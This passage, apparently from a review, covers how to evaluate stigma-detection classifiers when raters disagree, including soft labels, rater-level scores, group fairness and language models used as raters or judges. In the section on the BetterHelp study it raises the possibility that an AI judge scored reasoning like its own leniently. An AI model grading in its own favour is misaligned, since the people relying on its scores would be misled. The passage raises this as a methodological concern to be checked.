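With one rater, the correct prediction of 0.6 now averages 0.48 and the overconfident prediction of 1 averages 0.80. Cross-entropy has the same advantage, which is a reason not to abandon it completely. Either would be safer than Manhattan distance for data with as few ratings per text as the Reddit comments about drugs.

### Predicting each rater's answer

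Rater-level evaluation requires a separate prediction for every rater. For yes-or-no labels, the error is the share of wrong predictions. For ratings on a scale, teams can divide the size of each mistake by the length of the scale.

A and B predict the same answer for all five raters on each post, so both have an error of 4 / 20 = 0.20. No system that gives one answer per post could do better. Suppose that classifier C uses information about each rater and predicts "stigmatizing" on posts 2 and 3 for the three who have been addicted, but not for the other two. It gets one of the 20 votes wrong, an error of 0.05. Jury learning, the method behind the Reddit study's model, makes predictions of this kind.

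A useful baseline for C is a program that ignores the posts and always predicts each rater's most common answer. It would get 14 of the 20 votes right, for an error of 0.30. Without that comparison, a reader can't tell how much of a good rater-level score comes from knowing which raters are strict.

Training on every rater's labels doesn't guarantee better predictions of individual answers. In *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks*, Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues (2023) compared three kinds of model on two sets of tweets rated for offensiveness and one set of social media replies rated for irony. The table gives the F1 score (out of 100) for predicting individual raters' labels.

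| Model | Offensiveness, first set | Offensiveness, second set | Irony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on majority labels | 66.8 | 68.6 | 58.6 |
| A separate output layer for each rater | 61.9 | 66.6 | 57.3 |
| One shared output layer, plus a learned code for each rater | 69.7 | 71.1 | 59.7 |

The model with a separate output layer for each rater did worst on all three datasets, though only narrowly on two. Mokhberian and colleagues explain that a separate layer learns poorly when its rater has labeled only a few texts. A shared layer avoids this because it learns from everyone's labels.

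An average error can also hide large differences between raters. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, tested 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets and found larger errors for raters who disagreed more with others. The number of texts a rater had labeled made no significant difference. If people with a stigmatized condition are a minority among the raters and see stigma where others don't, a system could therefore have a low average error and still predict them worst. Some of the link between disagreement and error must come from careless raters, though, since random answers differ from everyone else's and can't be predicted. Reporting the spread of errors across raters as well as the average at least lets readers see who is affected.

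### Scores by group

To report scores by group, a team builds a separate reference label or soft label from each group's votes. In the example, most of the raters with lived experience found posts 1, 2 and 3 stigmatizing. Among the other raters, only post 1 had a majority. Classifiers A and B both flag posts 1 and 2, so they are right on three of four posts, or 75%, against either group's majority. But they miss post 3 according to the raters with lived experience, and wrongly flag post 2 according to the others. Equal accuracy could look like equal treatment, so the team also needs to report precision and recall by group.

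The distances from each group's soft label hold a surprise.

| | Manhattan, A | Manhattan, B | Soft Brier, A | Soft Brier, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five raters | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.003 |
| Lived experience | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Others | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.26 |

B matches the whole panel almost perfectly, but by Manhattan distance it is slightly worse than A for each group. On posts 2 and 3, A is very close to a group on one post and very far from it on the other, while B is moderately far on both, and their totals are equal. A scores better because it was more confident about the two clear posts. The soft Brier score penalizes large misses more, which puts B ahead for both groups. By both measures, B describes neither group well. A 60/40 split across the panel can mean that everyone finds a post borderline, or that one group objects and the other sees no problem.

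Real data contain splits like this. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (Leonardelli et al., 2023) describes a set of 1,120 English tweets about immigration and Brexit, which three Muslim immigrants in the UK and three other people labeled for hate speech. Whenever the two groups disagreed completely, the immigrants labeled the tweet hateful and the others did not. The published majority labels resolve ties at random, so the tweets on which the groups were most opposed received random reference labels. With only three people in each group, this pattern may reflect those six raters more than the groups they came from.

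Many datasets record nothing about their raters, but raters can still be grouped by how often they agree with each other. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Majority Voting* for 40 datasets covering sentiment, emotion and hate speech. These groups could separate strict raters from lenient ones, or careful raters from careless ones, and a team would have to find out which. Belay and colleagues report that modeling the groups improved classification, but they measured this against majority labels, so their scores don't show whether the models captured each group's view.

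Xu and Jurgens note that most fairness evaluations of this kind describe the gaps between groups without specifying an acceptable gap. Group scores also can't determine which group's answer a classifier should follow.

### The LeWiDi shared tasks

LeWiDi, short for Learning With Disagreements, is a shared task, a competition in which research teams build systems for the same data. It has run three times since 2021 and requires systems to predict the disagreement among raters. In 2023 its main measure was cross-entropy. The 2025 edition replaced it with Manhattan and Wasserstein distance and added a second task, predicting each rater's label. Fifteen teams submitted predictions that year.

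The four datasets in 2025 covered sarcasm in replies to imagined situations, irony in social media posts in nine languages, whether two questions mean the same thing (paraphrase), and whether one sentence follows from another (inference). None was about stigma. The table compares the best system with a baseline that always gives the most frequent answer in the training data.

| Dataset | Texts | Raters in total | Soft-label distance, baseline → best | Rater-level error, baseline → best |
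|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 7,036 | 872 | 1.170 → 0.746 (Wasserstein) | 0.239 → 0.156 |
| Irony | 18,778 | 506 | 0.518 → 0.422 (Manhattan) | 0.316 → 0.289 |
| Paraphrase | 500 | 4 | 3.231 → 0.983 (Wasserstein) | 0.362 → 0.080 |
| Inference | 500 | 4 | 0.595 → 0.233 (Manhattan) | 0.345 → 0.124 |

The gains were largest on the paraphrase and inference tasks, where the same four people labeled every item and wrote explanations for their labels. The top systems used those explanations, which stigma datasets rarely include.

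Irony is probably the closest of the four to stigma, because raters gave yes-or-no judgments about short posts, and those judgments often depend on what the writer meant. On the irony data, the best system predicted 71.1% of individual labels correctly, and the baseline 68.4%. No other system did significantly better than the baseline, and four of the eight entries did worse. The baseline was also an easy one, since it used the most frequent label overall rather than each rater's own. Leonardelli and colleagues suggest that the large number of raters made the task hard. That can't be the whole explanation, because the sarcasm data had more raters, with fewer labels from each, and the best system still cut the error by about a third.

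Soft-label scores on irony improved by 19%, compared with 9% for rater-level error. It seems easier to predict roughly how a panel will split than which raters will be on each side. Even so, the three best systems overall predicted individual raters' responses and added them up to get the soft label. Another team trained its system to minimize Manhattan distance directly and tied for first place on irony.

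Teams could use the raters' demographics, their earlier labels, or both. The winning system was a large language model that received as many of a rater's earlier labels as would fit in the prompt. Its developers found that these examples improved results greatly, while demographics made almost no difference. Results were more mixed for smaller models trained on the task, and one team found that nationality and ethnicity helped. Overall, these findings largely agree with the studies by Orlikowski and colleagues, in which knowing who the rater was predicted labels better than demographics did. But the recorded traits, such as age, gender, nationality and education, are poor indicators of whether someone has lived with a stigmatized condition, so the results don't settle whether knowing about that experience would help predict how a rater labels stigma.

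Leonardelli and colleagues acknowledge that every rater in the test data also appeared in the training data. A platform that wants to predict how its users will react to a post has no earlier labels from most of them. To test how well a classifier predicts the reactions of new people, a team would have to keep some raters, as well as some texts, out of the training data entirely.

### Predicting which texts will divide people

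A system that can recognize contested posts could send them to a larger panel or a human moderator and handle the rest automatically. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, tried to predict disagreement from the text alone, using three datasets of offensive, hateful and toxic language. The correlation between predicted and actual rating variance was about 0.3 to 0.45.

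Variance doesn't distinguish mild differences on a scale from outright opposition very well, so they also propose an opposition index:

opposition index = 2 × min(low, high) × (1 − middle)

Here "low", "middle" and "high" are the shares of ratings in each part of the scale. The index is 1 if half the raters choose the bottom and half the top, and 0 if either end gets no ratings. In the four-post example, posts 2 and 3 both have an index of 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. The models could tell texts with no opposition from texts with some, but they predicted an index of only about 0.4 for the most polarized ones. Such texts were rare in training, and a few careless ratings can create apparent opposition. Opposition may also depend partly on who happened to rate the text, which no model could infer from the words.

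On the toxicity data, the models reached an F1 of 0.92 for predicting whether raters would disagree at all. Always answering "yes" would give the same score, because raters disagreed at least slightly about roughly 85% of those comments.

These experiments used a small model to represent the texts, and a current language model might do better. Having only about four ratings per text in the offensiveness data also limits the scores, because the measured variance is often far from what a larger panel would have produced.

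### How many raters a test needs

With three raters, a soft label can only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. If 60% of people would call a post stigmatizing, most of a three-person panel will still label it "not stigmatizing" 35% of the time. The next table shows how far the observed share typically lies from the true 60%, and the average Manhattan distance for a perfect prediction.

| Raters per text | Standard error of the share | Average distance of a perfect prediction |
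|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| 50 | 0.07 | 0.11 |

The irony posts in LeWiDi had about five raters each, so a considerable part of the winner's distance of 0.42 may be sampling error that no system could remove. This matters less for comparing systems than for judging one. With enough texts, sampling error adds about the same amount to every system's average soft Brier score, so the better system still tends to win.

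Kohli's experiment shows that the number of raters needed depends on the measure. He trained models on labels from smaller panels and calculated their improvement over majority labels as a percentage of the improvement from using every rater. He repeated this on a task closer to stigma detection, using 990 chatbot conversations, each rated safe or unsafe by at least 58 people.

| Raters per text in training | Sentences: KL divergence | Sentences: entropy correlation | Conversations: KL divergence | Conversations: entropy correlation |
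|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% | 90% | 62% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% | 93% | 69% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% | 96% | 83% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% | 97% | 90% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% | 98% | 93% |

About ten raters were enough in training to get close to the right shares on average, but learning which texts people disagree about took 20 to 50. The test labels always came from the full panel, so the experiment doesn't show that ten raters are enough for a test.

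In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest number of ratings a test needs to reliably show that one model is better than another, and for the best way to divide those ratings between texts and raters. They used real ratings to simulate two models, one that answered as the human raters did and one that did the same but with 30% of its answers scrambled. The simulations kept track of which raters had labeled several texts.

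| Data | Measure | Ratings needed | Best division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of chatbot conversations | Accuracy against the majority | 5,000 | 125 texts × 40 raters |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | Distance between shares | 1,000 | 10 texts × 100 raters |
| Toxic comments | Accuracy against the majority | 2,500 | 2,500 texts × 1 rater |
| Toxic comments | Distance between shares | 1,000 | 50 texts × 20 raters |

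Measuring the distance between shares required fewer ratings in total but more raters per text. When the simulation ignored that the same people rate many texts, the best panels for this measure seemed smaller, at 40 instead of 100 for the conversations and 9 instead of 20 for the comments. A rater who is strict about one text is usually strict about others, so 1,000 ratings from a few people contain less information than 1,000 ratings from many.

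The usual three to five raters therefore seem too few for testing soft labels, but the numbers in the table won't suit every study. Scrambling 30% of the answers makes the models very different, and smaller differences would take more ratings to detect. Ten conversations may be enough to tell two simulated models apart, but they could hardly cover the different ways people express stigma.

Scoring each group separately requires even more raters. If a fifth of the available raters have lived experience and each text gets five raters at random, about a third of the texts will have no rater with lived experience. A team that wants separate scores has to recruit raters from each group and assign several from each to every text.

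Dataset creators also have to publish each rater's labels with an anonymous code. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compared the verdicts of different rater panels but could not use two of its four datasets, because their creators had discarded the record of who gave each label.

### Telling careless raters from dissenting ones

A single careless vote usually doesn't change a majority label, but it changes a soft label and counts fully in a rater-level score. Removing everyone who disagrees with the majority would solve this, but it would also remove the disagreement the test is meant to measure.

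Reliability models such as Dawid and Skene's treat consistent dissent as error. Xu and Jurgens describe a newer method, NUTMEG, that estimates reliability and the likely label separately for each subgroup. A rater who stutters would be compared with other people who stutter, but a rater who disagrees with their own group could still be marked as unreliable.

Showing some texts twice works better, provided the team chooses them well. Suppose each rater sees ten repeated texts and must give the same answer on at least eight to pass. Someone who answers at random will pass about 5% of the time. But in the experiment by Abercrombie and colleagues, careful people repeated only about 74% of their labels on disputed texts, and at that rate half of them would fail. On clear texts, where a careful rater might repeat 95% of answers, 99% would pass. The repeated texts should therefore be like posts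 1 and 4, on which people with and without the condition agree. They should include both clearly stigmatizing and clearly non-stigmatizing texts, because a person who always answers "yes" repeats every answer.

Asking raters to explain their labels can show whether a single label is a mistake or dissent. For LeWiDi's inference dataset, four raters explained each label they gave, and in a second round all four judged whether each explanation and label made sense, including their own. A label that its own rater rejects was probably a mistake, while one that its rater defends and others find reasonable should count in the soft label. The process took 7,732 extra judgments for 500 texts, so for most stigma datasets it would be practical only on a sample.

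Missing answers can also look like disagreement. Ohman and Koufakou (2026), in *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation*, had three research assistants label the emotions in 1,677 sentences of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. One labeled only 184 sentences and left most of the rest blank, although "no emotion" was an available answer. When the blanks were counted as "no emotion", this rater's average F1 with each of the others was about 0.08. On the 184 labeled sentences it was 0.38 to 0.39, not far below the 0.49 between the other two. Ohman and Koufakou concluded, partly from similar gaps in other work, that the rater had put little effort into the task, and they treated the blanks as missing. In a stigma dataset, counting skipped posts as "not stigmatizing" would make a rater who skips painful posts look like someone who sees no stigma in them.

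A team should set its rule for removing annotators before looking at the results, report how many people it removed from each group, and give the scores with and without them. In the Reddit study, the rule mostly removed workers who reported drug use, so any score by group would have depended heavily on whether those workers were included.

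## Whose judgments a classifier should be tested against

A soft label can record that 60% of a forum's members find a post stigmatizing, but the forum still has to keep or remove the post, and some members will disagree either way. Gordon and colleagues point out in their work on jury learning that no classifier can satisfy everyone, so someone has to choose whose labels it follows.

Better measurement can't settle whose judgments should count for more. The forum could learn exactly how many people with an addiction object to the post and how many others do, but whether to give the first group more weight depends on what the forum owes its members. A team that takes a majority vote has also made a choice, usually without discussing it. It has counted everyone equally and treated whoever happened to label the texts as representative of everyone.

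Some systems can avoid making one decision for all readers, for example by hiding a post only from those who would object to it. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, argue that personalization changes the problem without solving it, because someone must still decide when personalizing is appropriate. With stigma, personalization also means that the readers most likely to believe a stereotype still see the post.

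Fleisig and colleagues describe a range of standards from "democratic", where everyone's view counts equally, to "expert-driven", where a team asks only people who know the subject. They want teams to say openly which point on this range they chose, so that others can dispute it. The main candidates for judging stigma are the general population, people with lived experience, trained experts and, more recently, language models.

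### The general population

A rule that applies to everyone on a platform is easier to defend if it reflects what they think. Labels from the population also show how ordinary readers will take a remark, a factual question that experts can't answer by reflection.

Stigma draws on widely held beliefs, so a majority vote is least likely to label a stereotype as stigmatizing when the stereotype is most common. Suppose 70 of 100 people think that anyone with schizophrenia is likely to be violent. They read a landlord's post, "I don't rent to schizophrenics, I have other tenants to think of", as ordinary caution, while the other 30 see stigma. The majority label is "not stigmatizing", so a classifier that flags the post is scored as wrong. If a campaign later changes the minds of half of the 70, the label of the same post flips.

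Recruiting more raters doesn't correct for prejudice that is common in the population, because a larger sample only gets closer to the population's view. Fleisig and colleagues distinguish statistical bias from prejudice, which dataset builders often confuse. A rater whose labels are far from the average is statistically biased, but if that rater knows the community a text is about, the average may reflect the other raters' prejudice.

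It isn't clear how large this problem is in practice. In the experiment by Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues, people who thought a group less intelligent labeled only slightly fewer posts about it as hate speech. People who believe a stereotype about a group can also still recognize an insult to that group.

A defender of the population standard could instead ask raters how the people concerned would react. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested something similar by asking people what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find each of 120 online comments toxic, then comparing the guesses with those groups' own labels. The guesses were too low on average, and women and men guessed less accurately about each other than about their own group.

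Few teams have a representative sample of the population. Fleisig and colleagues note that American workers on Mechanical Turk are younger and more often white than the US population, and that a few prolific workers can dominate a dataset.

### People with lived experience

People with a stigmatized condition bear the consequences of remarks about it, and they often know things about it that others miss, such as that many blind people have some vision. Fleisig and colleagues cite research showing that teams rarely recruit raters for their lived experience, although a team building a medical dataset would readily hire doctors.

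Affected people seldom share one view, though. In the study of reclaimed slurs, members of the same community agreed only a little more than chance would predict. A team that adopts affected people's judgments as its standard still needs a rule for disagreements, such as when six out of ten people who stutter find a post demeaning. A majority vote can also override a smaller group within the community, such as trans people on a panel made up mostly of gay men. And some affected people believe the stereotype about their own group, as Goffman noted, so a man who thinks his drinking proves he is weak may see nothing wrong with a post that makes the same claim.

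Disagreement among affected people is a reason to ask many of them and keep the spread of their answers. Outsiders are not a better standard, since they also disagree with each other and usually know less.

A test of 1,000 posts with ten raters each requires 10,000 readings. If 50 people who stutter shared the work, each would read 200 posts, many of them mocking the way they speak. Fleisig and colleagues warn that such work can be an undue burden on a minority, especially if the finished system does little for that group. A team can pay well, limit how much each person reads, and use other raters for texts that are clear to everyone. But it would still have to show affected people a random sample of the supposedly harmless texts, because outsiders are likely to see no stigma in compliments like the one about autism making people smart.

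Scoring a classifier by group puts raters' privacy at risk, because the team has to record who has the condition. If a dataset lists a rater's age, gender and education next to "used illegal drugs in the past 30 days", a rater who is identified could lose their job. Deleting the individual records would make rater-level evaluation impossible. One compromise is to publish how many raters with and without the condition chose each label, and to share individual records only with researchers who agree to protect them. Raters should also be able to decline to say whether they have the condition. If the team counts those who decline as not having it, any difference between the groups will probably look smaller than it is.

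Xu and Jurgens also warn that modeling raters by group can reinforce the boundaries between groups and obscure the differences within them. That would be awkward for research on stigma, because Link and Phelan count separating "them" from "us" as part of stigma.

### Trained experts

Experts can apply a written rule to thousands of texts, and anyone can read the rule and object to it. Experts may also know about harms that a single reader can't see, such as how a phrase in a medical record affects the care a patient gets from the next doctor.

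Expertise alone doesn't make labels consistent, since even the specialists who built the mental health benchmark often disagreed. When experts do agree, it may only be because their training leads them to miss the same things, which is a particular concern when physicians judge other physicians' notes.

Dividing the work would address some of these problems. People with the condition could help write the definition and choose the examples, and trained raters could then apply them. Afterwards, other people with the condition could label a sample without the codebook, to show where their judgments differ from it. This takes time, and Fleisig and colleagues observe that researchers face pressure to collect data quickly.

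### Language models

Language models are by far the cheapest raters, and they do well at predicting how women would rate a comment. Amin and colleagues gave GPT models the same guessing task as their human participants. A single answer from a model predicted women's ratings about as accurately as the average of three to five women's own labels.

A model can estimate the share of women who find a comment toxic more accurately than one woman's label does. If the true share is half, her label is off by 50 percentage points whether she says yes or no, while a model that guesses 30% is off by only 20. The average of three to five women's labels is also easy to beat, because it often misses the true share by a wide margin. Adding more women keeps improving that average, but asking the model again mostly repeats the same error.

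Amin and colleagues still want human raters when a group is small or rarely studied, and when a result is legitimate only if the people affected take part. Both conditions apply to many stigmatized groups.

A harder test is whether a model can predict how people's judgments will split. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested this on hate speech, emotions in Reddit posts, and preferences between chatbot answers. They compared ordinary chat models with reasoning models, which had been trained on problems with checkable answers, such as math. On texts that divided people, the reasoning models did better in only 18% of matched comparisons. In a sample of outputs that Ni and colleagues read, the reasoning models usually predicted as if everyone would apply the guidelines in the same way, while the chat models took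 people's different backgrounds into account. Asking the chat models to think step by step improved their predictions, so reasoning itself was not the problem.

Neither type did well on the divided texts. Ni and colleagues chose texts where the smaller side had between a third and a half of the votes, so a program that always answered "50%" would be off by at most 17 points. The language models were off by 19 to 29 points on average, depending on the dataset and the method. A small model trained on human labels was off by only 9 to 15 points on four of the five datasets. On the hate speech dataset, which is the closest to stigma, the small model was off by 25 points and the language models did somewhat better. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better, but in this experiment larger models did only slightly better than smaller ones on the divided texts.

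To test what written reasoning contributes, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, gave one model's reasoning to another, using questions about pairs of sentences that 100 people had labeled. On one dataset, the choice of reasoning text explained 99% of the variation in accuracy, but only 9% of the variation in how closely the predictions matched the split in human labels. The choice of model reading the text explained 83% of the variation in that match. The reasoning determines which answer ranks first, while the model reading it largely determines how much probability the other answers get. Reasoning still brought predictions closer to the human split in nearly every case. These questions were about inference, however, and people may disagree about stigma for different reasons.

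Researchers also use persona prompting, which means describing to the model the person whose view they want. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested this on 23 open models, using human ratings of offensiveness, politeness and intimacy. Without a persona, the models' predictions were closest to the ratings of White and college-educated people. Adding a persona moved predictions toward the real ratings of majority groups and away from those of minority groups. This effect was strongest for offensiveness, worsened when a persona combined two traits, and appeared only in models trained to follow instructions.

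One of their examples is an angry Reddit comment about men telling women what to do with their bodies. Of the four women who rated it, two found it not offensive at all, one chose the middle of the scale, and one found it very offensive. When told to answer as a woman, Llama 70B assigned 84% probability to "not offensive at all" and almost none to the top of the scale. Four women are too few to represent all women, but the model predicted much less disagreement than there was among these four.

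*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) also found persona prompting unreliable and often the worst method tested. The personas in the study by Occhipinti and colleagues covered gender, age, race and education. A prompt to answer "as someone with schizophrenia" might easily do worse, since much of the writing about schizophrenia is by people who don't have it.

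### A language model as the judge of stigma

Some researchers already use a model's labels to measure stigma. *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma* (Sankar, Nafar and colleagues, 2026), a study by the online therapy company BetterHelp, tested eight language models. The prompts described fictional people with conditions such as depression or alcohol dependence and asked, for example, whether the model would want the person to marry into the family. The models' written reasoning contained much more stigma than their final answers. One model accepted a woman with depression because her condition was treatable, which implies that an untreatable condition would be a reason to refuse.

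The team had 336 responses from each model to label, so it used Claude Opus 4.5 to tag stigmatizing passages by type and by severity from 1 to 5. Two clinicians checked the tags on 100 examples. The final count was 98 correct tags, 5 wrong and 9 missing, for a precision of 95.1%, recall of 91.6% and F1 of 93.3%.

On the mental health benchmark by Baes and colleagues, no model had an F1 above 0.51. The BetterHelp evaluation used different texts and models, and also a different procedure. The benchmark's raters labeled the texts before their labels were compared with the models' answers. The BetterHelp clinicians saw the judge's tags first, each with a highlighted passage, a severity score and a short explanation. They accepted any severity within one point of their own, and when they disagreed about overlapping categories, they could count both as correct. Readers are probably more likely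 to accept a highlighted phrase when a reason is attached, and may overlook a phrase that isn't highlighted. The 93.3% therefore shows that two clinicians found the tags acceptable, but they might have marked different passages if they had started from the untagged text.

Claude Opus 4.5 was also one of the eight models under test. Its reasoning about a person with everyday worries received 18 stigma tags, compared with 40 to 58 for other models. It may have reasoned more carefully, or it may have been lenient when tagging reasoning like its own. Human raters who don't know which model wrote each text could check which explanation is right.

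Some of the tags are also open to dispute. In one story, a man who drinks heavily keeps canceling plans, and his family complains that he is unreliable. One model's response cast doubt on his reliability at work and was tagged as assuming that he can't be trusted, with a severity of 3. People who have had a drinking problem might agree with that tag or think the doubt was fair, but the study did not collect their views. Agreement with one set of labels shows that a judge can stand in for the people who made them, on similar texts. A panel of people with the conditions could still reject many of the same tags without either panel being wrong.

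### Matching the standard to the purpose

No single standard suits every use. Most of the evidence so far comes from labeling experiments, so conclusions about real systems depend partly on argument.

**Measuring attitudes over time.** To find out whether newspapers stigmatize schizophrenia less than they did twenty years ago, a researcher should have one panel, ideally of trained raters and people with the condition, label articles from every year. The panel should apply the same written definition throughout and see the articles in random order with the dates removed. If each year's public judged its own newspapers, more readers would label a stereotype stigmatizing as fewer accepted it, so measured stigma could rise while actual stigma fell. A change of raters can also distort the trend. The new member of the mental health team, for example, found stigma more than twice as often as the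 others.

The most harmful errors here are those that change over time. Suppose 20% of articles are stigmatizing in both periods, and the classifier at first catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It flags 24% of all articles. If writers then replace open insults with hints and the classifier catches only 40% of the stigmatizing articles, it will flag 16%. Stigma will seem to have fallen by a third, although it is just as common as before. The researcher should have people label a sample from each period, and report the classifier's recall and false alarm rate separately for each. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* goes further and uses human labels to correct estimates based on a model's labels, with more human labels from groups that the model represents badly. The researcher should also report the trend separately for each group of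 raters, since a decline that only outsiders see would mean something different from one that the stigmatized group also sees.

**Moderating a support forum.** On a forum for people with an addiction, a classifier should be tested against the judgments of members, both those who still use drugs and those who have stopped. Raters should judge whether to remove the post, since that is the decision moderators have to make. Fleisig and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were less likely to say that an outfit broke a dress code than to say that it had the features the code forbids. Members may likewise find a post stigmatizing and still want it to stay.

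Wrongly removing a post is probably the most harmful error, because the post may be someone's account of how a doctor treated them, or a plea for help from someone who describes themselves harshly. Members can report an insult that the classifier missed, but a newcomer whose first post disappears may not come back. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 posts are attacks, and a classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other posts. It will flag 18 attacks and 49 other posts, so nearly three quarters of automatic removals would be mistakes. With error rates like these, the classifier should only flag posts for a human moderator, not remove them. The forum should report precision on its normal mix of posts at the cut-off it uses, and count errors on self-stigma and on reports of stigma separately.

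For a tool that flags wording in clinical notes, patients with the condition should judge whether a phrase is demeaning, and clinicians should judge whether the note needs the information. These are separate questions, so the team should keep the two sets of labels apart. For example, patients may find "was intoxicated on arrival" humiliating, but the next doctor may need to know it. A tool that used only the patients' labels might suggest deleting the fact, and it might never suggest kinder wording if it used only the clinicians' labels.

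A missed phrase can stay in the record for years and influence everyone who reads it. A false alarm takes only a few seconds of a clinician's time, so the tool can raise more of them than the forum can, until clinicians start ignoring the flags. A suggestion that removes medical information is much worse than either error, so the tool should leave the rewriting to the clinician. The hospital should report recall against the patients' labels for each condition, the number of flags per 100 notes, and how often clinicians accept them. It should also make clear that the tool can't detect false statements about a patient, which were among the most common complaints in the Finnish survey.

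### Gaps without a standard of fairness

Whichever labels a team chooses, the classifier will fit some groups better than others. Xu and Jurgens criticize most evaluations for reporting such gaps without saying what would be fair, and suggest borrowing criteria from research on fairness in machine learning. One is equal opportunity, which requires equal recall for each group. A team would still have to choose among the criteria, because they can favor different classifiers. In an invented example, people who stutter find 40 of 100 posts stigmatizing, and other people find only 20 of those 40 stigmatizing. Classifier X flags all 40, while classifier Y flags the 20 that both groups find stigmatizing and 10 of the other 20. X has equal recall for both groups, but it matches the judgments of people who stutter on all 100 posts and those of other people on only 80. Y matches each group's judgments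 on 90 posts, but its recall is 75% for people who stutter and 100% for other people.

| | Accuracy, people who stutter | Accuracy, others | Recall, people who stutter | Recall, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier X | 100% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Classifier Y | 90% | 90% | 75% | 100% |

Y is fair if fairness means equal accuracy between the groups, and X is fair if it means equal recall. Moderators of a forum for people who stutter might prefer X because they think their members' judgments should prevail, in which case they aren't aiming for equality between the groups. A team can at least state its criterion and the largest gap it will accept before it sees the scores, preferably after asking the people affected. This prevents it from choosing a measure afterwards because it makes the classifier look fair.

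### Objections to perspectivism

In *What Does Perspectivism Mean?*, Valette (2024) objects to perspectivism more broadly, arguing that it mistakes sincerity for truth. A rater who honestly sees no stigma in a post reveals something about themselves, but the post's meaning also depends on who wrote it, where, and in reply to what. Valette compares perspectivism to the postmodern idea that all truths are equal, and links that idea to post-truth politics.

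The comparison fits some of Aroyo and Welty's slogans, such as "truth is a lie", better than perspectivist practice. Valette concedes that perspectivists don't claim to offer alternative scientific truths, and a team can keep a dissenting label without believing it is correct. The distinction between sincerity and truth still matters when testing a classifier. Even a classifier that predicts every rater's answer perfectly predicts only what people think about the texts, and they may all have missed something.

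Valette's complaint about working conditions is harder to answer. Keeping every rater's label does not change the low pay, the monotony or the exposure to abuse, and some of the variation it preserves may come from exhaustion. In Valette's view, perspectivism makes discrimination measurable without fighting it. The complaint applies especially to stigma detection, because the raters a team most needs are the people the texts insult.

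Valette would rather have researchers build text collections carefully and label larger units. One suggestion is to gather all of a habitual hater's posts, so that nobody has to sort them one by one. That could work for open hostility, but much stigma comes from relatives, doctors and well-meaning strangers, whom this method would miss. Valette's emphasis on whole texts in their original setting is more useful for detecting stigma. Raters who could read the full thread at their own pace would have more of the context that stigma depends on, though the same budget would produce fewer labels.
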